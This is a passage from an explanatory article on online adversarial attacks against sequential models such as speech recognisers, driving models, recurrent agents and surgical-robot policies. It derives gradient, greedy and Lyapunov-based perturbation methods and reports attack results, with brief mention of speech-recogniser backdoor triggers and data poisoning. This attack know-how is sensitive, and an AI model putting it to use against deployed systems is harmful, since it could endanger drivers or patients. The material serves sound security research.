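# Online adversarial attacks on sequential models: perturbations committed before later data arrive

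## What is an online adversarial attack, and how does it differ from an offline one?

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that causes the model to produce a wrong output. In an online attack, the input is a stream, such as live speech or the frames from a car's camera, and the attacker changes it while the model is processing it. The attacker must make each change, or perturbation, before later data arrive and cannot undo it. An offline attacker has the complete sequence and can try and revise changes anywhere in it before committing to any of them.

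An offline attacker who wants to fool a speech recogniser has a complete recording and can take time to compute a faint noise that turns one sentence into another in the transcript. *Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) reports that one offline method takes about an hour per clip. An online attacker, who plays noise from a loudspeaker while the recogniser transcribes a live conversation, has to choose the noise before hearing the words it will cover. Attacking a steering model, which outputs a wheel angle for each camera frame, poses a similar problem. To push the car out of its lane at a bend, the attacker has to alter frames before the whole bend has come into view.

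### The model and the perturbation

Both systems are sequential models: they read inputs one after another, and their outputs depend on earlier inputs. The simplest kind is the recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from one time step to the next as its memory of the stream. Joe, Shin and Hamm (2022), in *Online Evasion Attacks on Recurrent Models*, describe such a network with two functions,

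$$y_t = f(x_t, h_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = g(x_t, h_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the input at time $t$, $y_t$ the output and $h_t$ the hidden state. Whatever the network retains of $x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}$ sits in $h_t$. A change to one camera frame can therefore alter the steering angle for that frame and, through the hidden state, the angles for many frames after it. Not every victim model gives an output at every step. The voice-command classifier that Gong and colleagues attacked gives a single label once the whole command is in. Newer speech recognisers often use transformers, which relate the parts of a stretch of audio to one another directly and have no hidden state of this kind.

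The attacker replaces $x_t$ with $x_t+\delta_t$, subject to a limit on $\delta_t$. Without a limit, the attacker could substitute another input entirely. The usual limit is a norm bound, $\|\delta_t\|_p \le \epsilon$. With $p=\infty$, it caps the largest change to any single number in the input, such as the brightness of one pixel. With $p=2$, it caps the energy of the change, and with $p=0$, it caps how many numbers change. Gong and colleagues chose $p=0$ because a perturbation with a small total size is too quiet to pose much threat across a room, whereas a short, loud burst can pose one. Speech researchers also use the signal-to-noise ratio. Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) set it at 20 decibels in *Hearing the Unspoken*, which limits the perturbation's energy to a hundredth of the speech's energy. Below, $\Delta$ is the set of all perturbation sequences that the chosen limit allows.

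Attackers also differ in what they know about the model. A white-box attacker has the architecture and weights and can compute how the output responds to each input. If the model is recurrent, the attacker can also track its hidden state exactly by feeding the altered stream to a private copy. A black-box attacker knows less, and often can only submit inputs and read the results. Joe and colleagues assume white-box access. Gong and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the model without limit and read its confidence scores but cannot see its internals, a setting they call semi-black-box. An attacker without the weights may also train a substitute model and attack that, hoping the perturbation transfers to the target.

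### Computing a perturbation with gradients

The standard tools come from work on single images, where nothing arrives late. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,y)\big).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer $y$. Its gradient gives the direction in which to change each input entry to increase the loss. FGSM moves every entry by the full allowance $\epsilon$ in that direction. It needs one gradient, but the step is the best possible only where the loss is close to linear over that distance.

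Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\Delta}\big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L}(x+\delta^{(k)},y))\big).$$

Here $k$ counts steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\Delta$ moves a perturbation that has left the allowed set back to the nearest point inside it. For the $p=\infty$ limit, it clips each entry to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$. Both formulas push the model away from the correct answer. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer replaces $y$ with that answer and reverses the sign of the step.

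PGD is not guaranteed to find the best perturbation, because the loss has many local maxima and the search may stop at a low one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points for each of a few examples from two small image datasets. The maxima they found lay far apart but had very similar losses, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. Their evidence came from image classifiers, and a later example from speech fits the conjecture poorly.

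Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended gradient attacks to recurrent models. To calculate gradients despite the loop in such a network, they unfolded it into a chain with one copy per time step, so that the chain rule gives the effect of any input on any later output. Their main test attacked a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The attack was fully offline, because it could change a word anywhere in the review and run the classifier again after every change. It changed about nine words on average in reviews of about 71 words and reached a 100% error rate on the training reviews.

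### A sum of losses, part of it out of reach

For a stream, the attacker cares about a series of outputs. Joe and colleagues let the attacker name a target $y^a_t$ for each time step, for instance straight ahead for two seconds and then hard left, and add up the losses:

$$\min_{(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_L)\in\Delta}\ \sum_{t=1}^{L}\mathcal{L}\big(f(x_t+\delta_t,\,h^\delta_t),\,y^a_t\big), \qquad h^\delta_{t+1}=g(x_t+\delta_t,\,h^\delta_t).$$

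The superscript in $h^\delta_t$ indicates that the hidden state already includes the effects of earlier perturbations. Adding weights to the terms lets the formula cover other goals. For example, if every step except the last has zero weight and the goal is to cause any wrong answer at that last step, the formula describes the voice-command attack that Gong and colleagues studied.

An offline attacker runs PGD on this whole sum at once. If a change in the second frame turns out to spoil the effect of a change in the tenth, the next gradient step corrects it. The online attacker faces two constraints that rule this out: past inputs have already gone into the model, and future inputs are unseen. At time $t$ the losses before $t$ are constants, and only $\delta_t$ is open to choice. With $\ell_i$ for the loss at step $i$, the problem becomes

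$$\min_{\|\delta_t\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \ell_t \;+\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t+1}^{L}\ell_i \,\Big|\, x_1,\dots,x_t\Big],$$

with the later perturbations chosen in the same way when their turn comes. The expectation runs over the futures that are plausible given the stream so far. Nothing in the second term is available by direct calculation, yet $\delta_t$ affects all of it through the hidden state. A greedy attack drops that term and optimises the current output alone. A clairvoyant attack, which exists only as a yardstick, replaces the expectation with the real future.

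### Whether the attacker sees the current input

Researchers agree on these two constraints but differ on whether the attacker knows $x_t$ when choosing $\delta_t$, which changes what the attacker can do.

In the formula above, the perturbation at step $t$ is a function of $x_1,\dots,x_t$, so the adversary sees the current input before altering it. This timing suits attacks that intercept data on its way to the model. *Online Adversarial Attacks* (Mladenovic, Bose and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an adversary placed between an autonomous car's sensors and its control system, who receives each reading, alters it and passes it on.

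A loudspeaker in a room allows no such thing, since the attacker cannot hold back the speaker's voice. Gong and colleagues write the perturbation for this case as

$$r_t = g(x_1,\dots,x_{t-d-1}),$$

where $g$ is now the attacker's generator and $d$ is the delay that comes from processing the data and emitting the sound. Even with $d=0$ the current input is missing. In their experiment the delay was a hundredth of a second, which at 16,000 audio samples per second leaves the attacker 160 samples behind.

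Recent speech work uses "streaming" for both online and offline attacks. In *GhostWord* (2026), a study of hidden triggers planted in a speech recogniser during training, the streaming attacker can add the trigger either digitally, before the audio reaches the recogniser, or through a loudspeaker while the victim speaks. In the digital version, software takes in a chunk of audio, looks for the relevant segment, inserts the trigger and forwards the chunk, which briefly delays the stream. Because the attacker has the whole chunk before altering any of it, the attack is offline within each chunk and online between chunks.

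Computing time also makes the distinction between online and offline attacks less clear. On driving video, Joe and colleagues' forecasting attack needed about 0.25 seconds per step to come near its full strength, but the camera frames were only 0.03 seconds apart. An interceptor that slow has to either hold frames back, which the control system might detect, or work from frames about eight steps old, a delay much like that of sound travelling across a room.

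Xie and colleagues assume the harshest timing for the attacker, who listens to a prefix of one to four seconds, computes for up to a second, and then plays a three-second perturbation. The whole perturbation is computed from the prefix, so its last part is based on audio at least three seconds old. They justify this assumption by noting that the attacker's own noise masks the speech, so the attacker can't observe clean speech once the sound begins. Gong and colleagues' generator, by contrast, keeps receiving clean past inputs while it emits noise. Both are online over-the-air attacks in the general sense, but a success rate for one would not apply to the other, even on the same recogniser.

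### Waiting costs room to act

Delay forces the attacker to act on old data. An attacker may also choose to wait, and Gong and colleagues describe the trade-off involved. At the start of a sequence, the attacker can perturb every point but has observed none of them. As it waits, it observes more data and can choose a better perturbation, but fewer points remain to perturb, until none are left at the end.

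In one of their examples, the attacker had five short bursts of noise to place within a one-second command, and the generator kept updating its estimate of the best moments as more audio arrived. The estimate settled only after about half of the speech had passed, and by then the attacker had already used three of the five bursts.

Their generator acts throughout instead of choosing a single moment, and it revises its plan for the remaining points with every new observation. This reduces the trade-off but doesn't remove it, because the early perturbations are still based on little data. The attacker gains more by acting early if the victim network retains early inputs for a long time, and loses little by waiting if the network forgets them quickly.

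### Fixed, online and clairvoyant attacks in order

The least informed attacker prepares one perturbation before the stream begins and applies it to whatever arrives. If it works on many inputs, it is called a universal perturbation. Xie and colleagues classify attacks by how much the attacker knows about the input. They call this information hidden for a universal perturbation, partial for an online attack, and perfect for an attack that has the whole utterance. More information should help the attacker, and under certain conditions it provably cannot make the attack worse.

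This example adds numbers to an illustration by Gong and colleagues. Suppose a stream has two inputs, and the second is high or low with equal chance. The attack succeeds if the attacker pushes a high second input up or a low one down. The first input matches the second 80% of the time. A perturbation fixed in advance succeeds half the time. An over-the-air attacker with $d=0$ has heard the first input, assumes the second will match it, and succeeds 80% of the time. The clairvoyant attacker always succeeds. An interceptor also always succeeds here, but only because the input that matters is the current one.

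For the general case, let $J(x,\delta)$ be the damage that the perturbation sequence $\delta$ does on stream $x$, and let $\pi$ be an online rule, which computes each perturbation from the data that the timing allows. Then

$$\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathbb{E}\big[J(x,\delta)\big]\ \le\ \max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(x,\pi(x))\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}J(x,\delta)\Big].$$

The left-hand inequality holds because a fixed perturbation is an online rule that ignores its data, so the best online rule does at least as well. The right-hand inequality holds because, on any stream, the online rule produces an allowed sequence of perturbations, while the clairvoyant attacker picks the best allowed sequence for that stream. The clairvoyant attacker therefore does at least as well on every stream, and so also on average. Similarly, a longer delay never helps the attacker, because an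 attacker with fresher data can still use any rule that works with older data. Decision theorists call the difference between the two outer values the expected value of perfect information. It is 0.5 in the example, and the online attacker recovers 0.3 of it.

The result holds only on average and only for the best online rule. On a particular stream, a fixed perturbation may beat that rule by luck, although it can never beat the clairvoyant choice. Joe and colleagues present the greedy attack as a lower bound on performance, but a greedy attack optimises something other than the total, so a good fixed perturbation could do more damage.

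Both attackers must also face the same limits, including which part of the stream they may change. Gong and colleagues' formula sets the perturbation to zero for the first $d+1$ steps, so a fixed perturbation that starts at the first step is not comparable. Prefix attacks on speech are not comparable either, because the set of allowed changes is different when sound is added before the words instead of over them. *GhostPrefix* (2026), for example, prepares one short sound and puts it before the speech. This avoids having to line the sound up with the words, which an attacker cannot count on doing in a live stream.

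### Why experiments can reverse the order

The inequalities assume that every attacker finds the true optimum, and in practice none does. Xie and colleagues tested several attacks on Wav2Vec 2.0, a transformer-based speech recogniser with a word error rate of about 2% on clean speech. Their own attack is an online one: a trained generator receives the audio so far, a transcript of it and a language model's guess at the coming words. They compared it with a fixed perturbation, with their reimplementation of Neural Voice Camouflage (an online attack from 2022 that uses sound alone), and with 40 steps of offline PGD on the complete utterance. These are the word error rates with a one-second delay, the only delay they tried that leaves enough time for their whole attack to run. It took roughly 0.6 to 0.7 seconds from transcript to finished perturbation, and the language model's guess accounted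 for nearly all of that:

| Speech heard before acting | Fixed perturbation | Online, sound only (2022 design) | Online, sound and text | Offline PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 17.21% | 5.34% | 18.89% | 14.58% |
| 2 s | 10.62% | 3.19% | 18.95% | 13.17% |
| 3 s | 9.99% | 8.45% | 11.32% | 12.02% |
| 4 s | 11.15% | 8.78% | 18.68% | 11.56% |

The online attack with text beat offline PGD in eleven of the twelve combinations of prefix and delay. Its widest margin, 35.63% against 17.01%, came with a one-second prefix and no delay. The fixed perturbation beat PGD in three combinations and beat the sound-only online attack in all twelve.

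Xie and colleagues think the text makes up for the missing audio, but the comparison with PGD cannot establish that. An attacker with the whole utterance could run the same generator on the same prefix and obtain the same perturbation, so the best offline attack is at least as strong as the online one. They call PGD a ceiling, but the table reports only what PGD achieved in 40 gradient steps. The generator had trained on about 28,500 utterances and could output perturbations that 40 steps on a single utterance do not find. PGD also raises the loss that speech researchers use for training, while the table counts wrong words, and a perturbation that is excellent by one measure may be ordinary by the other.

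One of their controls supports this reading. When they replaced the language model's guess at the coming words with the recogniser's own transcript of them, the attack grew weaker in every test without delay. The generator still had the prefix, from which a perfect optimiser could have made the same guess, so the loss must come from training rather than a lack of information. The fixed perturbation may also have had an unfair advantage. Xie and colleagues repeat a three-second sound to match the length of the utterance, but a three-second window would need no repetition, so the fixed perturbation may have covered more of the speech than the other perturbations.

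Black-box access can also upset this order, because an attacker who optimises against a substitute model may overfit to it and do worse on the real victim. Mladenovic and colleagues found cases in which plain FGSM transferred better than PGD. Any comparison of an online attack with an "offline upper bound" therefore needs to examine the strength of the offline optimiser as closely as the online method. A small gap may mean that knowing later data helps the attacker little, or only that the offline attack is weak.

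### Which items to attack, and models that keep learning

In the attacks described so far, the attacker perturbs every step, or every step in a window, and the irrevocable choice is what to add. Mladenovic and colleagues instead study the irrevocable choice of which items to attack. Their attacker sees $n$ separate inputs one at a time, such as images on their way to a classifier, and may attack at most $k$ of them, because each attempt adds to the risk of detection. The method for computing a perturbation stays the same. The choice is difficult because the attacker can't return to an item it skipped, but using an attempt early leaves one fewer for easier targets that may arrive later. No hidden state links the items, so attacking one does not change the model's output on the next.

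All of these attacks happen at test time, when the model's weights no longer change, but online data poisoning targets a model that is still learning from the stream. In the formulation of Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, each item $z_t$ updates the model's parameters by a rule $\theta_{t+1}=f(\theta_t,z_t)$, and the attacker alters $z_t$ to steer the parameters towards a harmful setting. This resembles an attack on a recurrent model, with $\theta_t$ in place of $h_t$, and the attacker can be judged against the same benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues use "clairvoyant" for an attacker who acts step by step but knows all future data. Poisoned parameters, however, affect every later user of the model, whereas a corrupted hidden state lasts only as long as the sequence. Poisoning also takes effect later. Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online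 Learners*, alter the labels of training data and point out that this has no immediate effect, so even their greedy attacker must look one training step ahead. They found that a well-calibrated greedy attack could do as well as a clairvoyant one, but in their theoretical model successive inputs are independent draws, so past inputs give no specific information about the next. In speech and video, earlier data often helps predict what comes next, so a greedy attacker on a recurrent model can lose more by ignoring it.

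## What can an attacker do with only the current input and the hidden state?

A white-box attacker who sits between the sensor and the model knows the current input and the hidden state at step $t$. The simplest attack that uses them is the greedy attack, which solves

$$\delta_t=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_t+\delta,\,h^\delta_t),\,y^a_t\big)$$

at each step, usually with a few steps of PGD. The attacker passes $x_t+\delta_t$ to the victim and starts afresh on the next input. The computation per step stays the same however long the stream is, and the attacker needs no model of how the stream behaves. In exchange, the attack ignores what $\delta_t$ will do to later outputs.

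### A greedy attack that defeats itself

Take a model with two inputs and two outputs,

$$o_1=x_1,\qquad o_2=x_2-3x_1.$$

The attacker can change each input by at most 0.1 and wants the sum of the outputs to be large. The hidden state after the first step is $x_1$, and the second output subtracts three times this state. A greedy attacker raises $x_1$ by 0.1 because this raises $o_1$ by 0.1, but the same change lowers $o_2$ by 0.3. At the second step, the attacker raises $x_2$ by 0.1, which raises $o_2$ by 0.1. The total change is $0.1-0.3+0.1=-0.1$, so the attacker would have done better to leave the inputs unchanged.

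An attacker who works through the model before acting adds the two formulas and gets $o_1+o_2=x_2-2x_1$. Lowering $x_1$ by 0.1 and then raising $x_2$ by 0.1 changes the sum by +0.3. The attacker can choose the first move without knowing $x_2$.

If the coefficient is $c$ instead of 3, the greedy attack changes the sum by $0.1(2-c)$ and the planned attack changes it by $0.1(|1-c|+1)$. These are equal when $c$ is at most 1. When $c$ is between 1 and 2, the greedy attack still increases the sum, but by less than the planned attack. When $c$ is above 2, the greedy attack decreases the sum it is meant to increase. The loss from being greedy therefore depends on how strongly, and in which direction, the model carries an input forward.

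Planning without a forecast works here because the model is linear. If the second output were $x_1x_2$, the best direction to perturb $x_1$ would depend on $x_2$, and the attacker would have to guess $x_2$. Joe and colleagues distinguish knowledge of how the model behaves (victim model dynamics) from knowledge of how inputs relate over time (temporal dependence). A greedy attack uses neither. In their tests, an attack that used both had on average 138% of the greedy attack's success rate.

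For one class of problems, an attacker can act optimally using only the current state. In *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, Chen and Zhu (2019) studied an attacker who nudges a changing quantity to steer forecasts made from its recent values toward chosen targets. The attacker minimises a total penalty made up of the squared error of each forecast against its target and the squared size of each nudge. If the quantity evolves linearly with random noise, this is the linear quadratic regulator, a textbook control problem whose exact solution is a rule that computes each nudge from the current state alone. The attacker derives the rule by working backwards from the end of the period, so it accounts for later penalties. Future noise does not affect the rule because its average is zero. Chen and Zhu's greedy baseline uses the same state but minimises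 only the immediate penalty, ignoring the system's later behaviour.

### Pushing the hidden state off its path

Recurrent networks are nonlinear, so this exact solution is not available. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, kept the idea of a rule that reads the current state, and aimed the perturbation at the hidden state instead of the current output. Their victims are classifiers that read a sequence and give one label for it. They approximate the update $h_{t+1}=g(x_t,h_t)$ by a differential equation,

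$$\frac{dh}{dt}=F(h,x)=\frac{1}{\tau}\big(g(x,h)-h\big),$$

with a small constant $\tau$. The hidden state now traces a path, and the input steers it. Sequences of one class lead to a region of hidden states where the output layer gives that class a high probability. The attacker has to keep the path out of that region.

Control engineers often prove that a system settles down by finding a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that falls along every path until the system comes to rest. Deka and colleagues use a "Lyapunov-like" function $V(h)$, which is positive outside the region of the correct class and stays under a falling bound on normal paths. The attacker wants $V$ to rise. On the perturbed path $h^\delta$, the chain rule and a first-order expansion in $\delta$ give its rate of change:

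$$\dot V=\nabla V(h^\delta)^\top F(h^\delta,x+\delta)\ \approx\ \nabla V(h^\delta)^\top F(h^\delta,x)\;+\;\nabla V(h^\delta)^\top\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}(h^\delta,x)\,\delta.$$

The attacker can no longer influence the first term, and the second is linear in $\delta$. If each entry of $\delta$ may move by at most $\epsilon$, the largest increase comes from moving every entry by the full amount in the direction of its coefficient:

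$$\delta=\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}(h^\delta,x)\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla V(h^\delta)\Big).$$

The sign rule is close to FGSM with $V$ at the next hidden state as the loss. It needs one matrix of derivatives per time step, so the computation grows linearly with the length of the sequence, and the attacker does not have to unfold the network as Papernot and colleagues did. The attacker must know $x_t$ before the victim receives it, so an attacker with a loudspeaker could not apply the rule in this form to speech commands, which Deka and colleagues suggest as a target.

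To first order, the rule gives the strongest push available at that moment, but this may still be too weak to make $V$ rise. Deka and colleagues split the first term into the rate on the normal path, which is zero or negative, and a term proportional to the gap between the two paths. Earlier perturbations affect the first term through this gap, which can help or hinder the attacker.

The attack's success also depends on the choice of $V$. In the two-step example, an attacker who sets $V=-3h$, the effect of the hidden state on the output still to come, correctly lowers $x_1$, while one who sets $V=h$ raises it, as the greedy attacker does. In their first experiment, Deka and colleagues built $V$ from the network's current class probability, so their attack took no more account of later steps than a greedy one. This matters less when only the final label counts and the target stays the same.

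### The fixed-point variant

The sign rule relies on a linear approximation in $\delta$. To avoid it, Deka and colleagues track the gap $e=h^\delta-h$ between the perturbed and the normal path, for which the attacker runs a second private copy of the network on the clean stream. The gap obeys the exact equation

$$\dot e=A\,e+B(\delta)\,\delta,$$

where $A$ is the average of $\partial F/\partial h$ along the line between the two hidden states, and $B(\delta)$ is the average of $\partial F/\partial x$ between the clean and the perturbed input. The attacker looks for a perturbation that satisfies

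$$\delta=\alpha\,B(\delta)^\top e$$

for some small $\alpha>0$. With this choice, the second term of the gap equation contributes $2\alpha\|B^\top e\|^2$ to the rate of change of $\|e\|^2$, which is never negative. The perturbation therefore never pulls the two paths together, whatever $A$ does.

Since $\delta$ appears on both sides, the attacker starts from a guess, puts it into the right-hand side and repeats with the result. Deka and colleagues prove that this converges if $\alpha$ is small enough and the second derivatives of $F$ with respect to the input are bounded. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the solution points in the direction $(\partial F/\partial x)^\top e$, so its signs match those of the sign rule with $V=\tfrac12\|e\|^2$. The formula gives zero while the two paths coincide, as they do at the start, so the attacker must begin with some other small perturbation.

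The repeated evaluation makes this the slowest of their methods. A third version moves $\delta$ gradually towards the solution while the sequence runs, using the equation $\kappa\,\dot\delta=\alpha B(\delta)^\top e-\delta$ with a small constant $\kappa$. The distance to the exact solution shrinks exponentially until the error is proportional to $\kappa$. In their Python code, this version ran more than four times as fast as the repeated evaluation, but slower than the sign rule. Because it computes each perturbation from the previous step's input, gap and perturbation, an attacker who cannot see $x_t$ in time could also use it. Deka and colleagues do not discuss this advantage.

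### When the gap is certain to grow

The perturbation pushes the paths apart, but the network's own dynamics, the matrix $A$, may pull them together faster. Deka and colleagues rule this out with a condition on the matrix measure of $-A$. The matrix measure, also called the logarithmic norm, is

$$\mu(A)=\lim_{\theta\to0^+}\frac{\|I+\theta A\|-1}{\theta}.$$

$\mu(A)$ bounds how fast a solution of $\dot e=Ae$ can grow. Unlike a norm, it can be negative, in which case every solution shrinks. Similarly, $\mu(-A)$ bounds how fast a solution can shrink, so every solution grows if $\mu(-A)<0$. The theorem states that if $\mu(-A)<0$ at all times and for all gaps, a perturbation exists that makes the hidden state move steadily away from its normal path.

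For the norm that takes the largest entry of a vector, the measure has a simple formula, which Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks*, give in a more general, weighted form:

$$\mu_\infty(A)=\max_i\Big(A_{ii}+\sum_{j\ne i}|A_{ij}|\Big).$$

Deka and colleagues apply it to the basic recurrent network $h_{t+1}=\tanh(Uh_t+Wx_t+b)$. Their condition becomes

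$$\cosh^2\!\big(U_ih+W_ix+b_i\big)+\sum_{j\neq i}|U_{ij}|<U_{ii}\quad\text{for every unit } i.$$

Each unit's weight on itself must exceed the combined size of the weights it receives from the other units by more than 1. Such a unit amplifies small differences near the middle of its range, so they push it toward one end or the other.

The theorem requires this condition at every possible hidden state, but no choice of weights satisfies it everywhere, because some state between $-1$ and $1$ makes the argument of $\cosh$ at least $U_{ii}$ in absolute value, and $\cosh^2(U_{ii})\ge1+U_{ii}^2>U_{ii}$. The tanh function also keeps every hidden value between $-1$ and $1$, so two paths cannot keep separating exponentially. The condition can hold only in part of the state space, and growth is guaranteed only while both paths stay there.

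Even there, the attacker needs only to create a gap, because the network amplifies any gap by itself if $\mu(-A)<0$. A growing gap may still leave the label unchanged, since both paths may lie in the region of the same class. For the drifting version, Deka and colleagues also assume that $B^\top e$, taken at $\delta=0$, is never zero for a non-zero gap. This cannot hold when the hidden state has more dimensions than the input, as in all four of their test networks, because some gaps then lie in directions that the input cannot reach. The theorems explain how a small perturbation can have a large effect, but experiments are needed to establish whether it does.

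The opposite case is a contracting network, with $\mu(A)<0$ everywhere. The distance between any two paths with the same input shrinks steadily, and a bounded perturbation has a bounded effect, so stability is a possible defence. Davydov and colleagues work out when several types of continuous-time network contract. Deka and colleagues also derive an upper limit, for any network, on how far an attack can drive the state. Sensitivity to the input enters this limit as a factor, while sensitivity to the hidden state enters as an exponent, so the recurrent weights matter more than the input weights.

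### Tests on small networks

Deka and colleagues' 2020 experiments used networks with 2 to 128 hidden units. One network, with 56 hidden units, read MNIST images of handwritten digits row by row, as a sequence of 28 inputs. It classified 96% of 10,000 clean test images correctly. When the attack could change each pixel by 0.05, accuracy fell to 61.34%, and at 0.1 it fell to 29.76%. At 0.3 it was 10.29%, about the accuracy of random guessing.

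A second network recognised six activities from a phone's accelerometer and gyroscope data, with a test accuracy of 93.41%. Deka and colleagues attacked 300 recordings and counted only those the network had classified correctly before the attack.

| True activity | Success, any wrong label | Easiest target label | Success for that target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 88.71% | Walking upstairs | 54.84% |
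| Walking upstairs | 84.61% | Walking | 46.15% |
| Walking downstairs | 86.11% | Walking upstairs | 86.11% |
| Sitting | 100% | Standing | 97.73% |
| Standing | 100% | Sitting | 100% |
| Lying down | 20.97% | Sitting | 16.13% |

Sitting and standing give similar sensor signals, and the network already confused them on clean data. The attack had difficulty making the network mislabel lying down, and it almost never made the network label another activity as lying down. It did so in 5.77% of cases for walking upstairs and in none for the other four activities. An average success rate would not show how much the result depends on the pair of classes.

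The attack also worked on film reviews. Because a perturbed word vector usually corresponds to no real word, Deka and colleagues used the language model GPT-2 to generate 20 words that could follow the previous four. They considered only the words that lay in the direction of the computed perturbation, and chose the one closest to the original. They went through each review once, from start to finish. They give two examples but no success rate. In one example, the network's classification of a review changed from 99.99% negative to 97.88% positive, though some of the substitutes made little sense.

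None of these tests includes an offline attack, so they do not measure what the attacker loses by working online. The closest comparison uses a single sine wave. Deka and colleagues took a network with a hidden state of two numbers, which had to classify waves by their period, and used optimal-control software to compute a perturbation for one wave with the whole input known. The sign rule switched direction at about the same moments as this perturbation, and each made the network choose the wrong class with more than 94% confidence, though the sign rule raised that class's probability earlier. The optimal-control attack was penalized for the size of its perturbation, while the sign rule always used the full allowance of 0.15, so the two had slightly different goals. The comparison also covers only one input, so it does not establish that the sign rule is near-optimal in general.

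### Recurrent agents that dilute the attack

Greedy attacks did less well in recent work on a much larger recurrent system. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, attacked DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and acts on a recurrent state built up from camera images. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 24/255, had time for only a few gradient steps per frame, and had to finish before the agent's next step. They found that running PGD separately on every frame did little damage because the recurrent state smoothed out perturbations that changed rapidly from frame to frame, an effect they call recurrent dilution.

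For example, suppose the hidden state is a single number that keeps 90% of its value at each step and adds the perturbation. A steady push of size $\epsilon$ builds up towards $10\epsilon$, while a push that changes sign at every step never moves the state by more than $\epsilon$ and settles at a magnitude of about $0.53\epsilon$. A greedy attacker who optimises each frame from scratch has no reason to keep pushing in the same direction.

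On a simulated walking task, the unattacked agent earned a reward of 952.25. MAD, a frame-by-frame attack from 2020, reduced it by 1.84%, and a single fixed perturbation reduced it by 23.25%. Their effects on the agent's actions were closer, at 0.753 and 1.000 on the study's measure, so much of what MAD changed did not reduce the reward. Wang and colleagues' attack reduced the reward by 26.07%. Like MAD, it optimises each frame, but only within 32 directions extracted beforehand, and it smooths the result over time. Its objective uses the agent's critic, which estimates future reward from the current state and so serves as $V$. These comparisons do not isolate dilution as the cause, because MAD tries to change the current action while Wang and colleagues' attack targets the expected reward.

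### Surgical robots attacked one image at a time

Greedy attacks did far more damage in a study of robot policies for surgery. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) assumed an attacker who alters the video as it travels over the network to a surgical robot. They attacked ACT, Diffusion Policy and π0, three neural networks that turn a camera image and the robot's joint positions into movements. The robot had to lift a piece of foam from an artificial wound, to practice removing dead tissue (debridement), or push a needle through artificial tissue. These policies respond to the current observation, so an earlier perturbation affects them mainly by changing the position of the arm and the objects around it.

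The online attack runs PGD separately on each observation and is therefore greedy. In disruptive mode it maximises the squared distance between the attacked action and the action the policy would otherwise take. In steering mode it aims for that action plus a chosen offset at one or more joints. Jin and colleagues compared it with what they call an offline dataset attack, a universal perturbation optimised on the training images and added unchanged to every live image. That attacker never has the live sequence in hand, so the comparison sets an online attack against a fixed perturbation and has no offline attack in it. These are the task success rates in disruptive mode, with ten trials for each combination:

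| Task and policy | No attack | Random noise | Fixed perturbation | PGD per image | PGD time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debridement, ACT | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.08 s |
| Debridement, Diffusion Policy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 4.6 s |
| Debridement, π0 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.1 s |
| Suturing, ACT | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.10 s |
| Suturing, Diffusion Policy | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 4.8 s |
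| Suturing, π0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 s |

Random noise did little, so the failures came from the direction of the perturbations. PGD stopped every policy from completing either task, but it needed several seconds per image for Diffusion Policy and π0, so achieving those two results requires an attacker who can delay the video for that long. In an informal test, nine students watched recordings of the attacks and pressed a key when something looked wrong. They noticed PGD after 1.8 seconds on average, because the video visibly slowed down, and the fixed perturbation only after 6.3 seconds.

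Jin and colleagues avoided the delay with a third attack, a small network trained in advance to produce a perturbation for each image in under 20 milliseconds. In disruptive mode, this attack also reduced every success rate to zero. Its changes resemble shifts in lighting and have no strict size limit, so they could be larger than PGD's.

Steering the arm was much harder for the greedy attack, PGD, than making the task fail. When used for steering, PGD still reduced success to between 0 and 0.2, but it shifted the chosen joint by only −1.1% to 0.8% of the original movement. For Diffusion Policy and π0, the shift was slightly in the wrong direction on both tasks. The trained network achieved shifts of 0.2% to 4.6%, always in the intended direction, and these added up as the arm moved. Almost any large error can make a surgical task fail, so an attack that considers one image at a time is well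 suited to causing failure, but moving the arm to a chosen place requires many small, consistent pushes.

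## How much does forecasting the coming inputs help?

An attacker with a private copy of the victim model can calculate how a perturbation will affect later steps, but still has to guess the coming inputs. In tests on small recurrent networks, knowing the model helped roughly three times as much as forecasting the inputs. Attacks on speech recognition also use forecasts, but how much they help is harder to isolate.

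### An example with one perturbation

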